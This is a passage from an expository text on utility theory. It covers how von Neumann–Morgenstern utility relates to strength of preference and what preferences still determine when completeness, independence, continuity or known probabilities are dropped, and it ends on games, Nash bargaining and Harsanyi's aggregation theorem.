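John Broome called the view that the two scales coincide *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. He stated it in terms of how good outcomes are for a person, but we can state it for strength of preference, as the claim that vNM utility is a positive affine transformation of the strength scale. The hypothesis holds for gamblers in the eighteenth-century theory. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, quotes Cramer's observation that 100 million gives more satisfaction than 10 million, but not ten times as much. Cramer used this to explain why people will pay so little for the coin-tossing game, and he averaged the satisfactions without any further allowance for risk.

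One argument for the hypothesis comes from independence. If what happens when the operation succeeds cannot make what happens when it fails any better or worse, we need only weigh how likely each result is and how much is at stake in it. Someone who gives unequal weight to equally likely gains and losses of equal size seems to need a reason. The cautious patient's reason is that she wants to limit how badly things can go. Independence allows this, as long as a curved f expresses her caution and she averages the resulting utilities.

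Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, shows how to infer something like strength of preference from bets without stated probabilities. Suppose a gambler has two bets on a race between Red and Blue. Bet A pays £100 if Red wins and nothing if Blue wins. Bet B pays nothing if Red wins and £49 if Blue wins. He prefers A, but switches to B when we raise the payouts for Red to £400 in A and £225 in B and leave the payouts for Blue unchanged.

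Only the two payouts for Red changed, so A's advantage on Red must now matter less to him. In this sense, the step from nothing to £100 is larger for him than the step from £225 to £400, even though it involves less money. A gambler with square-root utility who thinks the horses equally likely to win would choose this way. Wakker's condition is that no other choices, on any horse, support the opposite conclusion. If a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, they fit expected utility with subjective probabilities and a continuous utility function exactly when this condition holds.

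Wakker suggests that this theorem may help to relate vNM utility to the older idea of strength of preference. It shows that an expected-utility maximiser behaves as if he used one scale of steps for all his bets. But a cautious person also meets the condition, with steps measured in f(s) rather than s, so the theorem cannot show that the steps measure strength of preference in any sense independent of betting.

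Broome's own, more radical defence is that we may have no precise idea of how much better one outcome is than another until we weigh gains against losses, which we do when we choose between gambles, among other times. If so, the patient's claim that her two steps are equal is too vague to conflict with her 90%, and her gambles make it precise. This would save the hypothesis, but if gambles give strength of preference its meaning, we can no longer use strength of preference to explain why she gambles as she does, as Cramer wanted to. It is also unclear why gambles should have this role rather than, say, her exchanges of physiotherapy for home help, which give a cardinal scale of their own.

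A defender could also say that the patient dreads dying on the operating table more than dying in general, and that we described her outcomes too crudely. In some cases this is surely right. But if we redescribe the outcomes every time the two scales disagree, no evidence could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is substantive only if we have some evidence about strength of preference that doesn't come from gambles. According to Moscati, there is still no consensus on whether vNM utility expresses intensity of desire.

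### Choosing between swaps

Baccelli and Mongin analyse ordinalism as three claims: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal this ranking. Lange denied the second claim, but relied on introspection to learn more than the ranking. Suppes thought that choices could reveal strength of preference too, and hoped to find evidence of this in choices between sure things. Baccelli and Mongin call his position choice-based cardinalism.

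His work on gambles does not establish this, though it improves on the argument from even-chance lotteries in one respect. He doubted that people's subjective probabilities match the stated ones, so he followed Ramsey in looking for an event that a person considers as likely to happen as not. Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel found this surprisingly difficult, because their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones. They eventually used a die marked with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, and offered bets of a few cents. The results did not settle whether people maximise expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin add that Luce and Raiffa's objection applies to this version of the argument too.

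They are more favourable to a proposal that Suppes and Muriel Winet made in 1955. In their example, a housewife has a toaster and a waxer. She can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she trades the toaster, Suppes and Winet infer that she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster more strongly than she prefers the blender to the waxer. The proposal uses no probabilities, and its axioms are directly about improvements, so the objection to vNM utility does not apply.

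Some choices of this kind are awkward because both trades are for the worse, so an experimenter has to force her to make one. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments on lotteries are no less artificial, and that the reversal condition lets us work out from her choices between gains which loss is greater. She also needs a real stake in the result, or she may not choose carefully.

A harder problem is that the housewife is also choosing between two final collections, a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender. If she likes toast with blended soup, she may trade the waxer for the blender even though the waffle iron is the greater improvement taken alone. The inference is safe only if the amount each appliance adds to the total doesn't depend on the other appliances. Debreu's theorem requires the same independence of separate attributes. The corresponding assumption in the argument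 from gambles is that a person who compares equally likely changes has no special attitude to risk.

Suppes and Winet also proposed comparing how much a person would pay, or how long she would work, for each improvement. This adds a new attribute, money or work, whose value may depend on the outcome. The patient might value money more if she were well enough to travel, so what she would pay for a cure would reflect her plans for the rest of her money as well as her dislike of pain. The method works only if her preferences about money are the same in sickness and in health, and if every difference between outcomes can be offset by some sum of money.

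Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend choice-based cardinalism by appealing to the swaps, but the evidence for it is thin. In 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility differences in this way. The method is also harder to apply to health than to appliances, because a person must have both things to choose which one to exchange. The housewife can own both a toaster and a waxer, but the patient cannot be both dead and in chronic pain. Her doctor could ask her to imagine having to choose, but would then be relying on the kind of answer that Allen did not count as a choice.

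## What remains determined when an axiom fails

The first patient's utility for chronic pain is 0.9 because we assumed that her preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that she knows the probabilities. If one of these assumptions fails, her preferences may still determine a great deal, but they usually don't determine a single utility function up to the choice of zero and unit.

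An assumption can be wrong about how people choose and still be right about how they ought to choose. Moscati gives the example of a man who agrees that buying a lottery ticket is not sensible and buys one anyway. Since the 1970s, experiments have produced robust evidence against expected utility theory as a description of how people choose, though no alternative has gained the consensus that expected utility theory once had. Most philosophers still accept the theory as a norm.

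### Completeness

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a choice between two treatments, one that should give 20 more years of life at 70% quality and another that should give 15 more years at 90% quality. A patient could think hard about this and still neither prefer one treatment nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, one extra month of life from the first treatment would make her choose it, but it may well not.

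McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) report in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern found completeness "very dubious". Aumann (1962) developed a theory that does not assume it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought that other axioms also describe real life inaccurately, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a norm.

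One way to represent incomplete preferences is with a utility function that works in one direction only. If the patient strictly prefers P to Q, then P has the higher expected utility, but P can have the higher expected utility without her preferring it. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, calls such functions Aumann utilities. (One of Aumann's theorems was false as he first stated it. Aumann (1964) repaired it by strengthening the continuity assumption or by requiring that finitely many linear functions define the preferences.)

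A single Aumann utility does not show which comparisons leave the patient undecided. A set of utilities does. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main theorem in 2004, and Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, extends it. If we drop completeness, keep transitivity and independence, and slightly strengthen continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that the patient likes P at least as much as Q exactly when

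Σ P(x)u(x) ≥ Σ Q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Suppose U contains two functions that disagree about how bad pain is:

| | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Chronic pain | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Occasional pain | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Recovery | 1 | 1 |

The patient prefers an operation with a 95% chance of recovery to chronic pain, because the operation's expected utility of 0.95 is higher than the utility of chronic pain under both of her utility functions (0.7 and 0.9). She prefers chronic pain to an operation with a 60% chance of recovery, because 0.6 is lower than both. At 80%, the operation has the higher expected utility under the first function but the lower under the second, so she has no preference between the operation and chronic pain.

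We can multiply the first utility by 10 and subtract 3 while leaving the second unchanged, since each function has its own zero and unit. We can also add the average of the two functions to the set, because an option that ranks higher under both functions also ranks higher under their average. In general, we can multiply the functions in U by positive numbers, add them together, add any constant, and include the limits of the results. The resulting functions form the *closed convex cone* generated by U and the constants. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same cone.

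With death at 0 and recovery at 1, this patient's cone allows chronic pain any utility from 0.7 to 0.9. Unlike separate ranges for each outcome, the cone also includes the fact that occasional pain is exactly halfway between chronic pain and recovery in both functions. The patient is therefore indifferent between occasional pain and a coin toss between chronic pain and recovery, even though neither kind of pain has a definite utility.

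The functions at the ends of the range are not Aumann utilities. The first assigns 0.7 to both chronic pain and an operation with a 70% chance of recovery, but the patient strictly prefers chronic pain. The functions between the ends generate the same cone, so we can leave out both ends. Gorno proves that we can always choose a set of only Aumann utilities.

In the extreme case, only the patient's ranking of outcomes is determined. U then contains every increasing utility function, and she prefers one lottery to another only when it first-order dominates the other. She might be that undecided, or she might have complete preferences that her doctor doesn't know. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) give both intrinsic indecision and partial identification as reasons to allow for incomplete preferences.

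For money, Karni and Vierø measure indecision by the range of certain amounts that a person can't compare with a gamble. Suppose a person's set of utility functions consists of the logarithm and the square root, and she faces an even chance of £100 or £400. The gamble is worth £200 by the logarithm and £225 by the square root, so her range is £25 wide. For small risks, the width is proportional to the largest difference in Arrow–Pratt risk aversion between any two functions in the set.

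A defender of completeness can point out that an undecided person may end up worse off by her own standards. Suppose the patient is offered an operation with an 85% chance of recovery. She has no preference between that and chronic pain, so she declines. She is then offered the 80% operation, again has no preference between it and the pain, and accepts, although she could have had the better operation. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, but then her past offers affect her choices even when they make no difference to her prospects.

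Leonetti also drops transitivity and continuity, keeping only independence and the trivial requirement that every lottery is as good as itself. The representation is then a family of sets of utilities. The patient likes P at least as much as Q if every set in the family contains at least one utility that puts P at least as high as Q. For example, suppose the sets are the three pairs that can be formed from three utilities. Every pair contains a utility that puts P at least as high exactly when at least two of the three utilities do, so the patient's preferences follow majority rule. If the utilities rank three treatments ABC, BCA and CAB, the patient prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is open to the money pump.

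### Independence and the Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, with prizes in millions of French francs:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Allais recommended the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utility function fits both choices. With u(0) set to 0, the first choice implies that u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500). The second implies that 0.11u(100) < 0.1u(500).

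Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, stress that Allais meant this as an argument about rational choice, not just a prediction about behaviour. He gave two reasons for the pattern. First, the certainty of a large prize is a good reason to take it, and the second choice offers no certainty. Second, a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it is the only chance of nothing than when it is added to an 89% chance of nothing.

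Savage thought people who choose this way are making a mistake. He imagined a draw from 100 numbered balls. In both choices, the safer option pays 100 on balls 1 to 11, while the riskier one pays 500 on balls 1 to 10 and nothing on ball 11. Balls 12 to 100 pay 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. These 89 balls therefore seem to give her no reason to favour either option, and each option pays the same on the other 11 balls in both choices.

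Some philosophers try to keep both the axiom and Allais's choices by redescribing the outcomes. They count getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million as "nothing, with regret", a different outcome from plain nothing. Mongin and Baccelli object that redescription removes the contradiction without explaining the choices, since the first choice no longer implies anything about the second. They also consider a two-stage version, in which a person who reaches the second stage has a 10/11 chance of 500 million. If she loses, she should be equally disappointed whatever she might have received at the first stage, because "bygones are bygones".

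That premise also helps defenders of independence. Once a person knows that the ball is among the first 11, she has to choose between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. If bygones don't matter, she will choose the same way in both problems. But someone with Allais's preferences makes different plans for the two problems, so in one of them she will want to abandon her plan. Anyone who accepts Allais's choices has to explain why she should stick to the plan, or why it is acceptable to change it.

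*Rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin proposed in the early 1980s, is one theory that allows the Allais choices. It takes the formula for expected utility from the proof of the dominance theorem and applies an increasing function w to each chance Pₖ of getting xₖ or better:

u(x₁) + Σ [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)]w(Pₖ), with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1.

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a weighting curve for monetary gains:

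w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

This curve gives w(0.10) = 0.186, w(0.11) = 0.195 and w(0.99) = 0.912. Going from certainty to 99% lowers the weight by 0.088, about ten times as much as going from 11% to 10%. If nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3, the certain prize in the first choice is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.912 + 0.3 × 0.186 = 0.968, so the person takes the certain prize. In the second choice, the chance at 100 million is worth 0.195 and the chance at 500 million is worth 1.3 × 0.186 = 0.242, so she takes the chance at 500 million. Without the weighting, she would take the chance at 500 million both times.

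As in expected utility theory, replacing u with au + b leaves the order of lotteries unchanged. If there are at least three outcomes that the person ranks differently and w is continuous, her preferences over all lotteries determine u up to such transformations and determine w completely. Utility is therefore still cardinal, but a person's attitude to risk now depends on w as well as u.

The standard gamble, however, no longer measures utility. If the patient is indifferent between chronic pain and a 90% chance of recovery, the utility of chronic pain is w(0.9), which is about 0.71 with Tversky and Kahneman's curve. Her answer fits both a utility of 0.9 with no weighting and a utility of 0.71 with weighting. (Their curve comes from gambles for money, and hers for life and death may be quite different.)

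We can distinguish the two explanations by asking her what chance of recovery is as good as a 50% chance of chronic pain, if the alternative in both gambles is death. If she maximises expected utility, she will answer 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If she uses the weighting curve, she will answer with the p for which w(p) = 0.71 × w(0.5), or about 27%.

Under the weighting curve, the operation with an 80% chance of recovery is worth w(0.8), or about 0.61. The patient refuses it because chronic pain is worth 0.71. If her doctor corrects her utility for chronic pain to 0.71 but then averages with the stated probabilities, the operation is worth 0.8 and looks better than chronic pain. The doctor would be right to recommend it if her probability weighting is an error she would want to correct, and wrong if it is a reasonable concern about risk. Her preferences determine u and w, but they don't determine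 whether w reflects an error or a reasonable concern. Mongin and Baccelli think that expected utility requires more than rationality does. Allais held this view, and Savage rejected it.

### Continuity and ordered lists of utilities

A patient who refuses any operation with a risk of death, however small, can't answer the standard gamble. She prefers living with chronic pain to an operation with a 99.999% chance of recovery, but prefers the operation if recovery is certain, so no chance of recovery makes her indifferent between the two.

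Melvin Hausner was the first to extend expected utility to preferences that violate continuity, in 1954, as Nakamura notes. He gave each lottery a list of expected utilities and compared the lists lexicographically, so the second number matters only if the first numbers tie, and so on.

The cautious patient needs two utilities. The first distinguishes only death from survival, and the second compares the ways of surviving:

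| | First utility | Second utility | Second minus 5 times the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chronic pain | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Occasional pain | 1 | 0.6 | −4.4 |
| Recovery | 1 | 1 | −4 |

We can use the last column in place of the second utility, even though it gives death the highest value. The second utility matters only when two treatments carry the same chance of death, and then subtracting 5 times the first utility lowers both expected values by the same amount. The distance between death and chronic pain on the second scale is therefore meaningless. But occasional pain is still 60% of the way from chronic pain to recovery, because all three have the same first utility.

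In general, we can replace each utility in the list with

aₖuₖ + (any combination of the earlier utilities) + bₖ, with aₖ above zero.

The first utility in the list has no earlier ones, so it is unique up to positive affine transformations. With n outcomes, the list never needs more than n − 1 utilities, because a lottery over n outcomes has n − 1 free probabilities and each tie at one level removes at least one dimension from the comparisons left for the next.

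Such lists suit people who put a constraint first. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes an investor who minimises the chance of ruin and, among investments with an equal chance of ruin, maximises expected wealth. But real options almost never tie exactly, so the second utility would hardly ever affect a choice. By her preferences, the cautious patient should not even travel to a clinic for pain relief, because she might die on the way. That the second utility matters so rarely is a good reason to doubt that many people have such preferences or should have them.

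As with the ranking of lives by length and comfort, an infinitesimal ε lets us combine the list into one utility. The patient's utilities are then 0, 1, 1 + 0.6ε and 1 + ε. An operation with an 80% chance of recovery is worth 0.8 + 0.8ε, which is less than 1, and even an operation with a 99.999% chance is worth less than 1. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove a similar general result for gambles with numerical payoffs. If a person can compare all the gambles in a suitably rich set, and her preferences are coherent in a sense similar to avoiding sure losses, then the gambles have expected values in a number system that extends the real numbers.

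McCarthy and colleagues drop both completeness and continuity. Independence and transitivity are still enough for a representation, but it may have to assign each lottery many lists. One lottery is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every list.

### Unknown probabilities

Sometimes no one can tell the patient her chances. Suppose her pain comes from either a trapped nerve or a damaged one, and the operation cures her if the nerve is trapped but kills her if it is damaged. In Savage's 1954 theory, nature is in one of several *states*, here the two conditions of the nerve, and an act gives an outcome in each state. Savage derived both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences between acts.

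Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, show that several subjective expected utility theories each use the same utility function in every state. The utility is then unique up to positive affine transformations, and the probabilities are unique.

Without a common utility function, the patient's beliefs become impossible to identify. Here are two versions of her probabilities and utilities:

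| | Trapped nerve | Damaged nerve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, version 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utilities of death, chronic pain and recovery, version 1 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| Probability, version 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utilities of death, chronic pain and recovery, version 2 | 0, 1.44, 1.6 | 0, 0.36, 0.4 |

The operation is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in version 1 and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 in version 2, and chronic pain is worth 0.9 in both. Any other act also has the same value in both versions, because the product of probability and utility is the same for each outcome in each state. So no choice can show whether she thinks the nerve is probably trapped, or thinks both conditions are equally likely but cares four times as much about what happens if it is trapped.

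If p is her probability for a state and q is any other positive probability, we can always write

p·u(x) = q·[(p/q)u(x)].

We can represent the same preferences with any set of positive probabilities if we rescale the utilities in each state to compensate. We can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state, since this changes every act's expected utility by the same amount.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's version of the theory, which Blume and colleagues set out, has an axiom requiring the person's preferences between lotteries to be the same in every state she considers possible. This does not solve the problem, because rescaling all the utilities in a state leaves her preferences within that state unchanged, so both versions of the patient satisfy the axiom. The axiom guarantees that a version with one common utility function exists, but we still have to assume that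 this version gives her real beliefs.

The assumption of a common utility function can easily be false. Suppose the patient is indifferent between receiving £100 if her physiotherapy works and £100 if it fails. If her utility function is the same in both states, she must think success and failure equally likely. But if money is worth twice as much to her when she is well enough to enjoy it, her probability of success is 1/3. We could treat "£100 while well" and "£100 while ill" as different outcomes, but then no outcome would occur in both states, and we would have no way to compare their utility scales.

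Another objection is that a person may not have exact probabilities. Mongin and Baccelli describe a simplified version of Ellsberg's 1961 example. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg chooses to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". If the prizes are equal, the first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. Ellsberg thought these choices reasonable because they favour known chances over unknown ones. They violate Savage's principle from the Allais case, since in each choice both bets give the same result if the ball is yellow.

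We can represent such doubts with a set of probabilities. In the theory that Karni and Vierø use, a person prefers one act to another if the first has the higher expected utility for every probability and every utility that she considers possible. The closed convex set of probabilities is unique. Someone who considers any chance of black from 0 to 2/3 possible has no preference in either of Ellsberg's choices. To get Ellsberg's answers, we need a further rule, such as judging each bet by its lowest chance of winning. She then prefers red to black, because their lowest chances are 1/3 and 0, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3.

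### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage's theory needs a strict separation between acts, states and outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead gave both probabilities and utilities to *propositions*, such as "I recover" or "I have the operation". A proposition's utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

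V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms for this theory in 1966. One is *averaging*: if the patient prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. Another, *impartiality*, makes comparisons of probability consistent. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and joining either to a better or worse proposition C gives equally desirable results. Then A and B must be equally probable, so joining either to any other separate proposition must also give equally desirable results.

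Mongin and Baccelli state how unique the result is. If we give the proposition that is always true a desirability of 0, we can replace V and P with

V′ = aV / (cV + 1) and P′ = P × (cV + 1),

as long as a is positive and cV + 1 is positive for every proposition. If we also let the zero move, the permitted transformations of utility have the form (au + b)/(cu + d), where ad − bc and cu + d are positive, and the probabilities change by the factor cu + d, scaled so that they still sum to 1.

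For example, a third patient is waiting for the results of a treatment and knows that she will die, stay in pain or recover. The table uses a = 1 and c = 0.5:

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Recovery or chronic pain | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chronic pain | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Recovery or death | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chronic pain or death | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.67 |
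| Death | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

Both versions rank all the propositions the same way and satisfy the averaging formula. In the first, death is twice as likely as recovery, and the step from chronic pain to recovery is twice as large as the step from death to chronic pain. In the second, both comparisons are reversed. Her preferences therefore don't determine which result she thinks is more likely or which step is larger.

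Ratios of differences no longer survive, but a ratio of two such ratios does. For any four desirabilities, the quantity

[(V₁ − V₃)/(V₂ − V₃)] / [(V₁ − V₄)/(V₂ − V₄)]

stays the same. With recovery, chronic pain, "chronic pain or death" and death in that order, it is 5/3 in both versions.

If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the allowed transformations are again only the affine ones. The term cV + 1 must be positive, but a sufficiently bad proposition would make it negative if c were positive, and a sufficiently good one would if c were negative. So c must be 0, which means that the probabilities don't change and V′ = aV. Mongin and Baccelli find it artificial to require unlimited desirabilities, because this condition concerns the numbers and not the preferences.

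James Joyce proposed a solution that Jeffrey had also considered, which is to ask the person which of two propositions she thinks more likely as well, and require her answers to fit her preferences. If the third patient says that death is more likely than recovery, her answer rules out the second version in the table, and a full set of such comparisons rules out every c except 0. The drawback is that we can no longer derive her beliefs from her preferences alone, as Ramsey and Savage hoped to do. Joyce accepts this because he thinks the rules for rational belief don't depend on the rules for rational desire.

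Jeffrey's followers argue that his theory demands less of people than Savage's, and averaging does seem a modest requirement. Mongin and Baccelli reply that Bolker's other assumptions are strong. Every proposition must be endlessly divisible into smaller ones, only the impossible proposition can have probability zero, and impartiality has little justification beyond its use in the proof.

The table lists the changes of numbers that each theory permits. In every row, a is positive.

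| Assumption dropped | What represents the preferences | Transformations left open |
|---|---|---|
| None | One utility function | au + b |
| Completeness | A set of utility functions | Any set that generates the same closed convex cone together with the constants |
| Independence (rank-dependent utility) | A utility function and a weighting function | au + b, with the weighting function fixed |
| Continuity | An ordered list of utility functions | For each function, auₖ + b plus any combination of earlier functions |
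| Known probabilities, with the same utility in every state | A utility function and probabilities | au + b, with the probabilities fixed |
| Known probabilities, with utility that may depend on the state | A utility function for each state and probabilities | Any positive probabilities, with utilities rescaled to match and a separate constant for each state |
| Separate acts, states and outcomes (Jeffrey and Bolker) | Desirabilities and probabilities of propositions | (au + b)/(cu + d), with probabilities multiplied by cu + d |

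## Utilities of several people: games, bargaining and sums

Each person's vNM utilities have their own zero and unit, so we can multiply one person's utilities by 200, leave another's unchanged, and still represent both people's preferences. A conclusion that combines the two sets of numbers should therefore still hold when we change each person's zero and unit separately, unless we can compare one person's utilities with another's.

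### Games

Suppose the first patient has arranged to meet her sister at one of two cafés, the Anchor or the Bell. Neither remembers which, and they can't contact each other. Both want to meet, but the patient would rather meet at the Anchor and her sister at the Bell. The first number in each cell is the patient's utility, and the second is her sister's.

| | Sister goes to the Anchor | Sister goes to the Bell |
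|---|---|---|
| Patient goes to the Anchor | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Patient goes to the Bell | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player could do better by changing only her own strategy. Both sisters going to the Anchor is one equilibrium here, and both going to the Bell is another. To check this, we only need to know that each sister prefers meeting to missing the other, so both remain equilibria under any strictly increasing transformation of either player's utilities. They are equilibria in *pure* strategies, meaning that neither player randomises. They are still equilibria if the players are free to randomise, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the expected utilities of the actions it might select, and so can't be higher than that of the best action.

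A ranking is also enough to show that one action dominates another, meaning it gives the player a better outcome whatever the opponent does. It isn't enough if the dominating strategy is random. Suppose a player has three actions. The first gives her 3 if her opponent plays left and 0 if he plays right, the second gives 0 and 3, and the third gives 1 either way. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an expected utility of 1.5 either way, so it dominates the third. If we change the 1 to a 2, her ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the third action is now her best reply to an opponent equally likely to play left or right.

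The café game has a third equilibrium, in which both sisters randomise. Let q be the probability that the sister goes to the Anchor. The patient's expected utility is 2q if she goes to the Anchor and 1 − q if she goes to the Bell. The patient is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/3. If her utility for meeting at the Anchor is 4 instead of 2, her ranking is the same, but the condition becomes 4q = 1 − q, so q = 1/5. In terms of the standard gamble, the patient with the original utilities thinks meeting at the Bell is as good as a 50% chance of meeting at the Anchor. With the new utilities, she thinks it is as good as a 25% chance.

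Oddly, when the patient becomes keener on the Anchor, only her sister behaves differently. The patient still goes there with probability 2/3, because that probability depends on her sister's utilities. The chance that they meet falls from 4/9 to 2/5.

Positive affine transformations do not change this equilibrium. If we multiply the patient's original utilities by 200 and add 50, the condition becomes 450q + 50(1 − q) = 50q + 250(1 − q), which again gives q = 1/3. We can also apply a different positive affine transformation to her sister's utilities, because each player compares only her own utilities with one another.

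Some changes that aren't affine also leave equilibria unchanged. The patient's choice depends only on the differences within a column, so we can add 10 to her utilities whenever her sister goes to the Anchor, just as we could add a separate constant for each state without affecting choices between acts. But this does change her ranking of the outcomes, because she would now rather miss her sister while her sister is at the Anchor (10) than meet her at the Bell (1). So we may learn less from the equilibria of a single game than from a full set of preferences over lotteries.

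### Nash's bargaining solution

Two people may be able to make an agreement instead of acting separately. Suppose Anna and Ben, two former patients, have to agree on how a hospital should spend a grant. Their utilities for the three possible plans are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If they can't agree, the hospital loses the grant, which each of them considers exactly as bad as their own least favourite plan. They can also agree to draw lots between plans.

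In 1950, John Nash proposed that they should maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement outcome,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. Here both are 0. The product is 0 for X and Z and 0.3 for Y, and no lottery between the plans does better than Y.

If we triple Ben's utilities, every product triples, so Y still has the highest. In general, if we replace u₁ by a₁u₁ + b₁ and u₂ by a₂u₂ + b₂, then b₁ and b₂ cancel in the differences and the product is multiplied by a₁a₂. The same agreement still maximises it, so we don't need to compare Anna's utilities with Ben's.

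Nash derived the product from four conditions. The agreement must be efficient, so that no other agreement would be better for one person and at least as good for the other. If the two people's situations are symmetrical in utility terms, they must get equal utilities. Separate affine transformations of their utilities must not change the agreement. Removing options they didn't choose must not change it either.

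Only the product satisfies the conditions. To prove this, rescale the utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product is at (1, 1). No possible agreement can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1, which is the highest possible. All the possible agreements therefore lie in the triangle of pairs that sum to at most 2. If the whole triangle were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). By the fourth condition, (1, 1) is still required when the unavailable pairs are removed. By the third, undoing the rescaling doesn't change which agreement is chosen.

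Other increasing transformations can change the result. If we square Anna's utilities, her utility for Y falls to 0.36. The best agreement is then a coin toss between X and Z, where the product of utilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.18 for Y.

The solution also depends on the disagreement outcome. If Anna has a private fallback with a utility of 0.5, the solution becomes a lottery with a 62.5% chance of Y and a 37.5% chance of X. Her expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. This is plausible as a prediction of what bargainers will do but harder to defend as an account of fairness, since Anna gets more only because she has a better fallback. The solution also ignores how much is at stake for each person. The same two rows of numbers could represent their preferences even if Ben's life depended on the grant and Anna only wanted a more pleasant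 waiting room.

### Adding utilities

Someone who wants to take account of the stakes might add the utilities instead. With the numbers in the table, the sums are 1 for X, 1.1 for Y and 1 for Z, so Y is best. Tripling Ben's utilities changes nobody's preferences, but the sums become 1, 2.1 and 3, so Z is best.

Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change how the options rank by their sums, because every sum changes by the same amount. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either. Only the ratio between the two people's units matters. If Anna's utilities have weight 1 and Ben's have weight w, the sum is highest for X when w is below 0.8, for Y when w is between 0.8 and 1.2, and for Z when w is above 1.2.

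Debreu's additive utilities for physiotherapy and home help had a common unit because the patient's own trade-offs between the two linked their scales. Anna's and Ben's preferences don't link their scales in this way.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that weighted sums follow from conditions that say nothing about adding. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences of a social observer who ranks the same lotteries on behalf of everyone. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, a condition known as *Pareto indifference*. The theorem is that the observer's vNM utility v is a weighted sum of the individuals' vNM utilities plus a constant:

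v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

If the observer also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference (*strong Pareto*), the weights can all be positive.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, found a mistake in Harsanyi's own proof and gave a short one of their own. It goes roughly as follows:

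1. Each lottery gives a list of expected utilities, one for each person. If two lotteries give the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. The observer's expected utility is therefore a function F of the list.
2. If we mix two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the weighted average of the two old ones. The observer satisfies the same axioms, so the same is true of the observer's expected utility. So F of an average of two lists is the average of F of each.
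3. A function with this property can only be a weighted sum plus a constant.

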